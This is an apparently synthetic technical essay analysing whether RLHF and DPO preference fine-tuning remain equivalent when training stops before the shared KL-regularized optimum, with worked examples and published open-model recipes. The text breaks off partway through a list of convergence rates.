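# Preference fine-tuning stopped before convergence: what a shared optimum does and does not tell us

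## Preference fine-tuning, its theoretical optimum and the checkpoint that gets deployed

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions, collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response in each pair people prefer, and train the model to produce responses more like the preferred ones. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Researchers often call them equivalent because in theory they share the same best solution, which a short formula describes exactly. But deployed models come from finite training runs, which can end some distance from that solution.

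### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model can be treated as a *policy*, written π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Preference training starts from the *reference policy*, π_ref, which is usually a model that has been trained to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out the recipe that later RLHF work follows: the policy starts as a copy of the reference, a reward model is fitted to human choices, and the policy is then trained to increase its reward while a penalty keeps it close to the reference.

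The data are *preference pairs*. Each consists of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. To turn such choices into a score, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

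P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Raters are predicted to choose each of two responses half the time when their rewards are equal, and to choose the better one 80% of the time when its reward is higher by log 4, about 1.39. These predictions depend only on the difference in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

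A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates r. Developers fit it by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones. They use one reward function for all raters, so it in effect represents the taste of a single "mythical user", a term from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025).

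### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if training only maximized the reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, since any probability left on a second-best response lowers the average reward. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference.

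The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

The average runs over responses drawn from p, so the order of the two distributions matters. *Reverse KL*, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the trained policy's own responses. *Forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. If training moves all the probability to A, the reverse KL is log 5, about 1.6. The forward KL is infinite, because the trained policy never produces B and the reference does. Reverse KL is large when a policy generates responses that the reference would hardly ever generate, and comparatively small when it only drops some of the reference's responses. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, with the example data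 in place of the reference. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the short proof, along with a bound showing that the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability on any region covered by the data approaches zero.

RLHF uses reverse KL. For each prompt, it seeks the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The weight β sets how heavily distance from the reference counts against reward, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Developers usually optimize this objective with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on samples from the current policy is called *on-policy*.

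The maximizer takes only a few lines to find. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, do it as follows. Write out the KL term and collect everything under one average:

J(π) = −β · E_{y∼π}[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The product inside the second logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it:

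π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting π* back in gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, called the *KL-regularized optimum*. It is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

In the two-response example, if raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the reward gap is log 4. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, so the optimal policy produces A half the time. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is 16 and the optimal policy produces A 80% of the time. At β = 2, the multiplier is 2 and it produces A a third of the time. As β falls from large values toward zero, the optimal policy moves from near the reference toward always producing the highest-reward response. The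 policies along this curve form the *tilted family*, which statisticians know as a one-parameter exponential family.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential formula for the optimal policy through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and through control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the two directions of the KL penalty and shows that the exponential form depends on which is used. With forward KL, the optimal policy is instead proportional to π_ref(y|x)/(c − r(x,y)) for some constant c above the highest reward, which is generally a different policy.

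The last equation for J shows that a policy π falls short of the best possible score by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). This KL term measures distance to the optimum, unlike the penalty, which measures distance to the reference. When there are more than two responses, many policies lie at the same distance from π*, so two models with equal scores on the RLHF objective can still behave differently.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

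Rafailov and colleagues' idea was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β · log Z(x), which is the same in both, cancels. The resulting formula for human preferences contains only the optimal policy and the reference, with no reward model.

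Define the *margin* m as the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference:

m = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Putting a trainable policy where π* stood, and fitting it to the data as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · m)]

where the average is over the preference pairs. In the running example, with 80% of the labels favouring A, the loss is lowest when β · m equals log 4. At β = 1 that multiplies the odds of A by 4 and arrives at the same even split as RLHF. No sampling is necessary along the way: DPO is normally *offline*, meaning that it trains on a fixed dataset. That the two methods agree on the optimum in general, and not just in a toy case with two responses, rests on several premises about the preferences, the data and the flexibility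 of the model.

### IPO and a finite target

Real datasets often contain one label per pair, so the recorded preference is unanimous even if a second rater would have disagreed. For such a pair, the DPO loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the DPO solution therefore drives the rejected response's probability to zero and the KL penalty becomes ineffective.

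Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

L_IPO = E[(m − 1/(2β))²]

IPO gives every pair a finite target margin of 1/(2β) and penalizes overshooting it as much as undershooting. Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, a uniform reference, and raters who always prefer the first response. DPO's solution gives the first response probability 1 for every β. IPO's gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The drawback is that all pairs get the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that this strengthens the training signal on pairs where the true reward gap is small and weakens it where the gap is large.

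IPO has a different optimum from DPO and RLHF. Its minimizer is also a KL-regularized optimum, but its reward is the probability that a response beats a rival drawn from the distribution that produced the data. For example, when 80% of labels favour A and 20% favour B, IPO's squared loss is smallest at a margin of 0.3/β. With β = 1, that raises A's probability from 20% to about 25%, whereas DPO and RLHF raise it to 50%.

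### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

Even with a formula for the best policy, producing a model takes *gradient descent*. A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the *learning rate* scales the size of the move. Each update is called a *step* and normally uses a small batch of examples. An *epoch* is one pass through the dataset. With 170,000 preference pairs and 64 pairs to a batch, an epoch takes about 2,650 steps. The run's *path* is the sequence of policies it produces, starting from the reference policy, and a *checkpoint* is the policy saved at one point on that path.

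In the running example, suppose the margin m between A and B is the only parameter, and β and the learning rate are both 1. The slope of the DPO loss is then σ(m) − 0.8. The margin starts at 0, since the policy starts as a copy of the reference, and the first step takes it to 0.3. Later steps are shorter because the slope flattens as the margin grows. After five steps the margin is 0.93, and the policy produces A about 39% of the time. At the minimum of the loss, the margin would be 1.39 and the policy would produce A 50% of the time. A run stopped after five steps therefore gives a policy that was trained at β = 1 but is the DPO optimum for a β of about 1.5. With only two responses, the policy can vary in only one dimension, so any stop between the reference and the optimum matches the optimum for some larger β. A real model can vary in many more dimensions, so a checkpoint from an unfinished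 run may not match the optimum for any β.

The settings of a training run affect the path the policy takes as well as the objective. Rafailov and colleagues by default used β = 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which they raised from zero over the first 150 steps. They trained the reward model in their sentiment experiment for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out data, a different criterion from the loss being minimized. In one of the comparisons of methods related to DPO in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained for a single epoch and tuned the learning rate. The 2019 recipe even allowed developers to vary β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, in which case the optimum changes as the policy moves towards it.

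*Early stopping* means ending a run before the loss has reached its minimum, whether as a safeguard or because the budget has run out. Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard way to curb DPO's overfitting. It also weakens the argument from a common optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining a target distribution from approximating it, and the equivalence of RLHF and DPO concerns only how the target is defined.

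In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) consider the set of policies that a run can reach under some restriction, such as one epoch at a fixed learning rate. They prove that the best policy in that set under the RLHF objective can differ from the best under the DPO loss. In a test with three responses, they added the same penalty on large values to both methods. The two learned policies were almost identical without the penalty and moved apart as it grew. The theorem shows only that a difference is possible, not how large it would be for a language model, and a run that stops after one epoch may not find the best policy it could reach. Still, the possibility is reason to ask what two methods with the same minimizer have in common when both are stopped before reaching it.

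## The argument that preference methods are equivalent, premise by premise

The word "equivalent" can make at least five different claims about two training methods:

- *Same minimizer*: one policy is the best under both objectives.
- *Same loss*: the two objectives rate every policy alike, up to a constant.
- *Same gradient*: from any given policy, both methods change the parameters in the same way.
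- *Same path*: two runs that start at the reference pass through the same policies.
- *Same behaviour*: the resulting models respond to prompts alike.

If two methods had the same loss function, their gradients would also be equal, so two runs with the same starting point, optimizer and data order would follow the same path and behave alike wherever they stopped. Sharing only a minimizer doesn't guarantee this. For example, x² and x⁴ are both smallest at zero, but their slopes differ almost everywhere else.

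The DPO derivation shows only that the two objectives have the same minimizer, π\*. Its algebra is about π\* until the last step, which substitutes a trainable policy on the grounds that fitting the data will bring that policy to π\*. The derivation never compares the two objectives at any other policy.

The running example at β = 1 shows the difference. At margin m, DPO's slope is 0.8 − σ(m). For an RLHF run that follows its exact gradient, the slope is p(1 − p)(log 4 − m), where p is the current probability of A. Both slopes are zero at m = log 4, but at the start DPO's is 0.30 and RLHF's is 0.22. With a learning rate of 1, DPO has the larger margin after two steps (0.53 against 0.43) and the smaller one after ten (1.21 against 1.27).

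Showing that two methods have equal gradients takes a separate proof and usually a different algorithm. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) note that RLHF and DPO can share a solution and still differ in trajectory and speed. They study an online version of DPO that draws its training pairs partly from the current policy and partly from two shifted copies of it, one pushed further from the reference and one pulled back towards it. On each prompt, the gradient of this version approximates RLHF's, apart from a step size that varies by prompt. The approximation worsens as the range of rewards grows or the fit to the true reward gets poorer. In an experiment that multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the multiplier.

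Even the claim of a common minimizer rests on five premises:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
2. The data cover every response the policy could produce.
3. The policy class is unrestricted, so that some setting of the parameters gives π\*.
4. The loss has a finite minimizer.
5. Training reaches it.

### Bradley–Terry preferences

Bradley–Terry assigns each response a single reward, and the rewards of any two responses determine how often raters prefer one to the other. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Raters prefer A to both alternatives more often than not, but no three rewards reproduce these percentages. Under Bradley–Terry, the 60% for A over B and the 90% for B over C would require raters to prefer A to C 93% of the time.

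The optimum then depends on which pairs the developers collect. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work this out for IPO, where the reward of a response is its average win rate against sampled rivals. If the developers sample A, B and C equally often, B averages 60% and A only 57%, because B beats C so often. If C makes up a tenth of the samples and A and B share the rest equally, A averages 55.5% and B 49.5%. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, equal sampling makes B 1.4 times as likely as A, while rare sampling of C makes A 1.8 times as likely as B. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with three or more responses, there are preferences with a perfectly consistent ranking for which a suitable choice of samples can put the best response in any position except last.

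DPO has a similar weakness. At its optimum, the policy's implied average win rate for each response against the sampled rivals equals the response's actual average win rate against them. If Bradley–Terry holds, the true rewards meet this condition for any sampling scheme, so the optimum doesn't change with the sampling. Otherwise it does, and in the example DPO ranks A and B the same way IPO does.

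RLHF and DPO still share an optimum if they train on the same pairs. RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss that DPO uses, so a flexible reward model learns the same rewards. Their optima differ when they train on different pairs, for instance when one of them collects new comparisons from its current policy. Even when they share an optimum, it lacks its usual interpretation, because there is no true reward for it to maximize.

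It's hard to say how often real preferences depart this far from the model. Chen and colleagues used human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset to build preference tables for sets of four responses. After filtering, 118 tables had cycles, in which no consistent ranking exists, and 4,924 had a strongly consistent order. But they compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as one of the dataset's rating scales, which can itself create cycles.

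### Data that cover the responses

The DPO loss includes only responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build a counterexample with three responses, only two of which the reference policy produces. The learned policy's rewards for those two are both too low by the same small amount, so their probabilities add up to less than one and the third response gets the rest. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the reverse KL is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

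The remainder can be large. With a reward error of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the third response receives 63% of the probability. The DPO loss is still at its minimum, because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two covered responses, and that ratio is exactly right. Song and colleagues construct a similar failure for IPO.

RLHF avoids this outcome because it computes its penalty on the policy's own samples. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the reverse KL of the RLHF optimum is at most 2R/β. The reference policy has zero penalty, so the optimum's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference, which is at most 2R. This guarantee depends on bounded rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with an unlimited score for the third response would break RLHF in the same way, but they point out that developers routinely clip or normalize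 rewards. The bound also doesn't show whether the reward model is right about a response that was absent from its training data.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the infinity is an idealization. If the reference produces a response once in a billion samples and training moves half the probability onto it, the reverse KL is just under 10. At β = 0.1, that lowers the RLHF objective by about one unit of reward, a substantial but finite loss.

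Song and colleagues also prove that if the reference gives every response enough probability, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective shrinks with the square root of its average squared reward error. They trace the "folklore" of equivalence to the much stronger assumption that the learned policy matches the true reward at every response. Supervised learning is normally accurate only on responses like those in the data.

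An experiment on summarizing Reddit posts added a reverse-KL penalty to DPO, estimated from the policy's own samples. After one epoch with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the reverse KL was 49, compared with 69 for DPO without the penalty, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 was 50.5%, compared with 44.4%. Any such penalty should reduce the KL, so the higher win rate is more informative. It suggests that some of DPO's movement away from the reference model did not improve quality.

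### An unrestricted policy class

Rafailov and colleagues' proof lets the policy be any distribution whatsoever. A network with a fixed architecture can represent only some distributions, and a reward model is limited in the same way. Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited data and perfect optimization when one or both of these limits matter:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
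|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π\* | Both methods reach π\* | DPO reaches π\*; RLHF can fall short |
| Policy class lacks π\* | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can fall short | Either method can win |

RLHF does well with a limited policy because it first learns the reward and then searches the available policies for the one that scores highest. DPO picks the available policy that best predicts the raters' choices, which may not be the one that scores highest. When the reward model is weak, DPO has the advantage, because RLHF optimizes the wrong target and DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

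An unrestricted class is sufficient for a common optimum, but not necessary. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO still perform equally when the reward and policy classes are both too small, as long as every available reward function corresponds to an available policy and vice versa. In practice the two classes often don't match in this way. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for instance, had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

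The policy is also probably harder to learn than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy writes one token at a time, so each token choice has to reflect the value of all the ways the reference might continue the text. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. A suitable reward-learning procedure needs a number of examples roughly proportional to k log d, while DPO needs a number proportional to d, even though both model classes contain the right answer. The task is artificial, but it shows that methods with the same optimum can need different amounts of data.

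Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on a dataset of safety preferences. They froze the first half of the policy's layers to restrict it, and trained only the last layers of the reward model to weaken it. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was restricted and the reward was exact, but lost when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable. These results agree with the theory, but because the runs were finite, the results can't fully separate the effect of a restricted model class from that of unfinished training.

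### A finite minimizer

The DPO loss has no minimum on a dataset with one label per pair. Any policy that gives the rejected response almost no probability, and the preferred response some, brings the loss on the pair close to zero. Hu and colleagues show that the set of limiting solutions is therefore the same whether the reference produces the preferred response 1% or 99% of the time, and that β doesn't select among these solutions. They prove the same for a family of DPO variants that replace KL with other divergences.

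That set of solutions is large. If there is a third response, a policy that produces the preferred response 1% of the time and the third response 99% of the time does as well as one that always produces the preferred response. Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the optimizer, and implicit-bias theory studies this dependence.

The reward model in RLHF has the same problem in principle, because its loss also keeps falling as the reward gap widens. Clipping the reward solves the problem for RLHF, since the KL-regularized optimum for a bounded reward is always finite. DPO has no separate reward to clip. A model too small to fit all the labels could have a finite minimum, but then its policy class is restricted.

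Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition. They state that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in every pair more probability than the rejected one:

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β

This fails when the reference leans heavily towards the rejected response and β is too large for the reward gap to overcome it.

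The "only if" part is too strong. In the running example at β = 2, the RLHF optimum produces A a third of the time although most raters prefer it, so the condition fails. But with labels split 80 to 20, the DPO loss is smallest at a margin of log 2, which also produces A a third of the time, so the two methods still agree exactly. In their proof, Yang and colleagues consider a pair whose label always points the same way and show that a larger margin would lower the DPO loss, which is true whether or not their condition holds. The equivalence fails in their proof because the loss has no finite minimizer, and they acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra is valid either way.

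They do identify a real risk for stopped runs. A policy can improve on the reference for a given pair, and so lower the DPO loss, while still giving the rejected response a higher probability. In the running example at β = 1, five steps raise A's probability from 20% to 39%, but B remains more likely. As the margin grows, the gradient on a pair weakens, so progress slows. If all the labels for a pair agree, the gradient never reaches zero and unlimited training would eventually make the preferred response more likely, but a finite run may end before that happens.

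Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct by starting DPO from references they had deliberately misaligned. The share of pairs in this intermediate state rose and then fell during training, but many pairs were still in it at the end. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat quality, the DPO models had length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17%. A variant of DPO with an extra margin requirement, which keeps the gradient strong for longer, reached 24% to 28%.

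### Training that reaches the minimizer

Suppose the other four premises hold but the run stops early. By Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues, the policy with the lowest RLHF loss within a set S of reachable policies need not be the one with the lowest DPO loss. Architecture, weight decay and numerical precision also restrict S, so the theorem is not limited to early stopping.

The proof uses a simple case with two responses, a reference that produces each half the time, and β = 1. Here π\* produces each response as often as raters prefer it. Apart from constants, the RLHF loss is then KL(π‖π\*). DPO fits the raters' choices by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing KL(π\*‖π). Both divergences are zero only at π\*, so they have the same minimizer if S contains π\*. If it doesn't, they may have different minimizers in S.

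For example, suppose there are two prompts, each with two possible responses, and training can reach only policies that produce the first response with the same probability p on both prompts. Raters prefer that response 90% of the time on one prompt and 50% on the other. The DPO loss is smallest when p is the average of these, 70%. The RLHF loss is smallest when the log-odds of p are the average of the two log-odds, which gives 75%. RLHF penalizes a policy more than DPO does for producing responses that are rare under π\*, so it gives more weight to the prompt on which raters nearly agree.

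The gap between the two answers depends on how often raters prefer the response. At rates of 60% and 50%, the answers are 55.00% and 55.05%. At 99% and 50%, they are 74.5% and 90.9%. Theorem 3 applies equally to both cases because it does not quantify the gap.

They do not always differ, either. With one prompt and two responses, suppose that S contains the policies from the reference up to some point short of π\*. Both losses decrease all the way from the reference to that point, so both methods select the policy there. Early stopping also preserves the equivalence in some more complex cases, by acting like a stronger KL penalty.

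The theorem is also an incomplete model of early stopping because it gives both methods the same set S. A run's gradients determine which policies it can reach, and RLHF and DPO have different gradients. A run may also miss the best policy it could reach, so two runs could finish further apart or closer together than the constrained minimizers.

Hu and colleagues' test with three responses has similar limits. The test used a squared penalty with weight α to represent weight decay, and the two methods' results moved apart as α increased. The preferences matched probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reference probabilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and both methods trained for 100 epochs at β = 0.1.

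This confirms that a constraint can separate the methods, but it doesn't measure the effect of early stopping. The optimum in this setting produces the top response 99.9% of the time, and the penalty pulls both policies away from it towards a uniform distribution. How far each policy moves depends on the scale of its loss. Doubling the DPO loss would leave its unpenalized minimizer unchanged but halve the relative weight of α. Some of the measured distance may therefore come from a difference in how the methods balance loss and penalty, rather than from the two directions of KL.

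Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO's practical success can't simply be credited to its link with RLHF. To support this, they derive the same DPO loss from a Gaussian model that has no connection with rewards or reinforcement learning, though they don't believe that preference labels are Gaussian. They argue that a loss should be judged by the policies it produces under realistic constraints, however it was derived.

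### What the optimum still explains

A defender of the equivalence can accept all of this and reply that the optimum explains what β means and where training is heading, and was never meant to describe every checkpoint. Hu and colleagues' tests support this for preferences that are not unanimous. When they trained DPO to convergence on their three responses, a large β left the policy near the reference, and a small β moved nearly all the probability to the top response, as the formula predicts. Someone choosing β needs to know this, even if the run will stop early.

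With one label per pair, β still has its familiar effect of keeping the policy near the reference, but only because training stops before convergence. The DPO loss depends on β · m, so a loss of 0.1 on a pair corresponds to a margin of about 2.3 at β = 1 and about 23 at β = 0.1. If training stops at a given loss, a larger β leaves the policy closer to the reference. This fits Hu and colleagues' observation that DPO models reflect the reference in practice, and do so more at larger β, even on data for which the minimizer does not depend on the reference.

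The reply is strongest for runs that nearly converge. The shortfall on the RLHF objective is β · KL(π‖π\*), so a policy with a small enough shortfall must be close to π\*, whatever path it took. But when β is small, as it often is, a policy with a small shortfall can still be far from π\*. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.1 units of reward means a KL divergence of 1 from the optimum. In the running example, the policy that always produces A has a reverse KL of only 1.6 from the reference. Whether the optimum is a good guide to a particular model therefore depends on how far from it the run ended, and we can't determine that distance from a falling training loss alone.

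## How far trained models are from the optimum

Published recipes show how long preference training lasts but give only indirect evidence of how far from the optimum it ends. This evidence comes from open models, because closed laboratories disclose little about their training lengths, KL coefficients or reasons for choosing a checkpoint.

### Published training lengths

One of the most detailed accounts is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 trained these models on example responses, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning. The DPO stage lasted one epoch on 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, depending on the model, or about 1,200 to 2,000 steps at 128 pairs per batch. Learning rates peaked between 7 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ and then fell linearly.

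Ai2 deliberately stopped early, tuning the dataset size along with the learning rate because more pairs did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell. Scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had not levelled off by then. Training used each pair only once, so the falls are unlikely to come from memorizing labels.

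The researchers compared candidate checkpoints on a suite of benchmarks, then read the checkpoints' answers to a set of informal questions they called "vibe tests". For the non-reasoning model, they also weighed scores against response length. None of these criteria is the DPO loss. Even a run this short can change a model a lot. The 7-billion-parameter non-reasoning model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.8% to 43.3%.

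Some earlier recipes ran for longer. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) describes how the developers of Zephyr, a 2023 chat model, ran DPO at β = 0.1 for three epochs on 64,000 pairs in batches of 32, or about 6,000 steps. Zephyr's developers kept the last checkpoint because overfitting did not seem to hurt performance. Liu and colleagues repeated the recipe but kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Their model scored 14.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and Zephyr scored 13.4%, so the choice of checkpoint seems to have mattered little there.

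Developers also choose β by how well the model performs when training stops. When testing β, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values and four learning rates in each setting to find each method's peak performance. A β chosen this way works well for a run of that length, but its optimum might be a worse model than the optimum for another β.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty

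In Olmo 3's last training stage, many of the rewards come from programs that check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For open-ended chat, another language model scores the response. The algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

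Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for 1,400 steps, its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750, and its smaller non-reasoning model for 450. Those 450 steps used 28,800 prompts, about a sixth of the dataset, not counting prompts that the algorithm discarded because every response earned the same reward. Training time is one reason to stop, since a step took about 1,000 seconds in a typical run, and 750 steps at that pace would take almost nine days.

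None of these runs had a KL penalty. *Olmo 3* describes leaving it out as common practice and cites other recent recipes that do the same. The objective in such runs is reward alone, so the KL-regularized optimum is not the target, and every policy that always earns full reward is equally good. One of these policies is the reference restricted to its highest-reward responses, which is the limit of the tilted family as β falls to zero, but it scores no higher on the objective than the others.

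Some pipelines have no preference-based reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal.

Ai2's researchers found that removing the KL penalty did not destabilize training or cause over-optimization. But *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO and no KL penalty improved strongly on chat while getting substantially worse at mathematics. The two findings may be compatible. When Ai2's researchers trained only on precise instruction-following, scores on that skill rose and chat scores fell, but training on a mixture of tasks avoided this trade-off. A broad mixture may therefore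 partly substitute for a KL penalty by rewarding the abilities that the penalty would otherwise have protected.

Other runs keep a small penalty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, used a KL coefficient of 0.01, as did *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on Hebrew language models. A coefficient this small puts the optimum at an extreme. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly half the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, so it practically never makes a mistake. A policy that is right 90% of the time collects 90% of the reward, but its reverse KL from the optimum is at least 9.7. The optimum's own reverse KL from the reference is only 0.69. (GRPO often rescales rewards within each group, so its coefficient isn't exactly β.)

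A training run can be long in epochs but short in steps. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes runs of about 20 epochs without a KL penalty, but with 7,500 problems and batches of 1,024, 20 epochs take only 140 steps.

| Run | Method | Length | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | DPO | 3 epochs, about 6,000 steps | β = 0.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, retrained | DPO | 1 epoch, 2,905 steps | β = 5, divided by response length |
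| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | DPO | 1 epoch, about 1,200 steps | β = 5, divided by response length |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning | DPO | 1 epoch, about 1,600 steps | β = 5, divided by response length |
| Olmo 3 7B, non-reasoning | DPO | 1 epoch, about 2,000 steps | β = 5, divided by response length |
| OLMo 2 1B, retrained | RLVR | 2,604 steps per stage | 0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | RL | 1,400 steps | none |
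| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning | RL | 750 steps | none |
| Olmo 3 7B, non-reasoning | RL | 450 steps | none |
| Overtraining study | RLVR | about 20 epochs, 140 steps | none |

### The margin that the optimum requires

To interpret a step count, we need to know how far the policy has to move. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one response to another. The DPO loss for that pair is smallest when β · m equals log 9, so at β = 0.1 the margin m has to reach about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm). Training would have to multiply the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

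At the same β, IPO's target margin is only 5 nats for each labelled pair. If the labels for a pair split 90 to 10, IPO's loss is smallest at a margin of 4 nats. An IPO run that stops at 4 nats on such a pair has therefore reached its optimum, while a DPO run that stops there has covered less than a fifth of the distance to its own.

For long responses, a margin of 22 nats requires only a small change in the probability of each token. If both responses have 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly, training has to raise the probability of each token in the preferred response by about 6% and lower that of each token in the rejected response by about 5%.

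A training log that gives only the loss is enough to put a lower bound on the average margin. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.5 on a pair corresponds to a margin of 4.3 nats, and a loss of 0.3 to 10.5 nats. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, an average loss of 0.5 over many pairs means that the average margin is at least 4.3 nats, and it could be much larger if a few pairs have high losses.

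Ai2's β of 5 belongs to a different scale. Its version of DPO divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens, so for a 500-token response it acts like an ordinary β of 0.01. It also has a different optimum. If the usual premises hold, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y| · (r(x,y) − c)/β)

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Length therefore magnifies the effect of reward, in both directions. Unless all responses have the same length, this policy is generally outside the tilted family, so even a fully converged run would miss the RLHF optimum.

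For the reasoning models, Ai2 always marked a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. When the labels never conflict, the DPO loss has no finite minimizer, so a run on such pairs has to stop short of the minimum.

### Convergence rates in a simple model

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove how quickly each method must converge in a simplified setting. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are weighted sums of features up to a normalizing constant. With n preference pairs and t steps, the remaining error is at most of the following order:

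- RLHF, fitting the reward model by gradient descent: (1 − 1/n)^t
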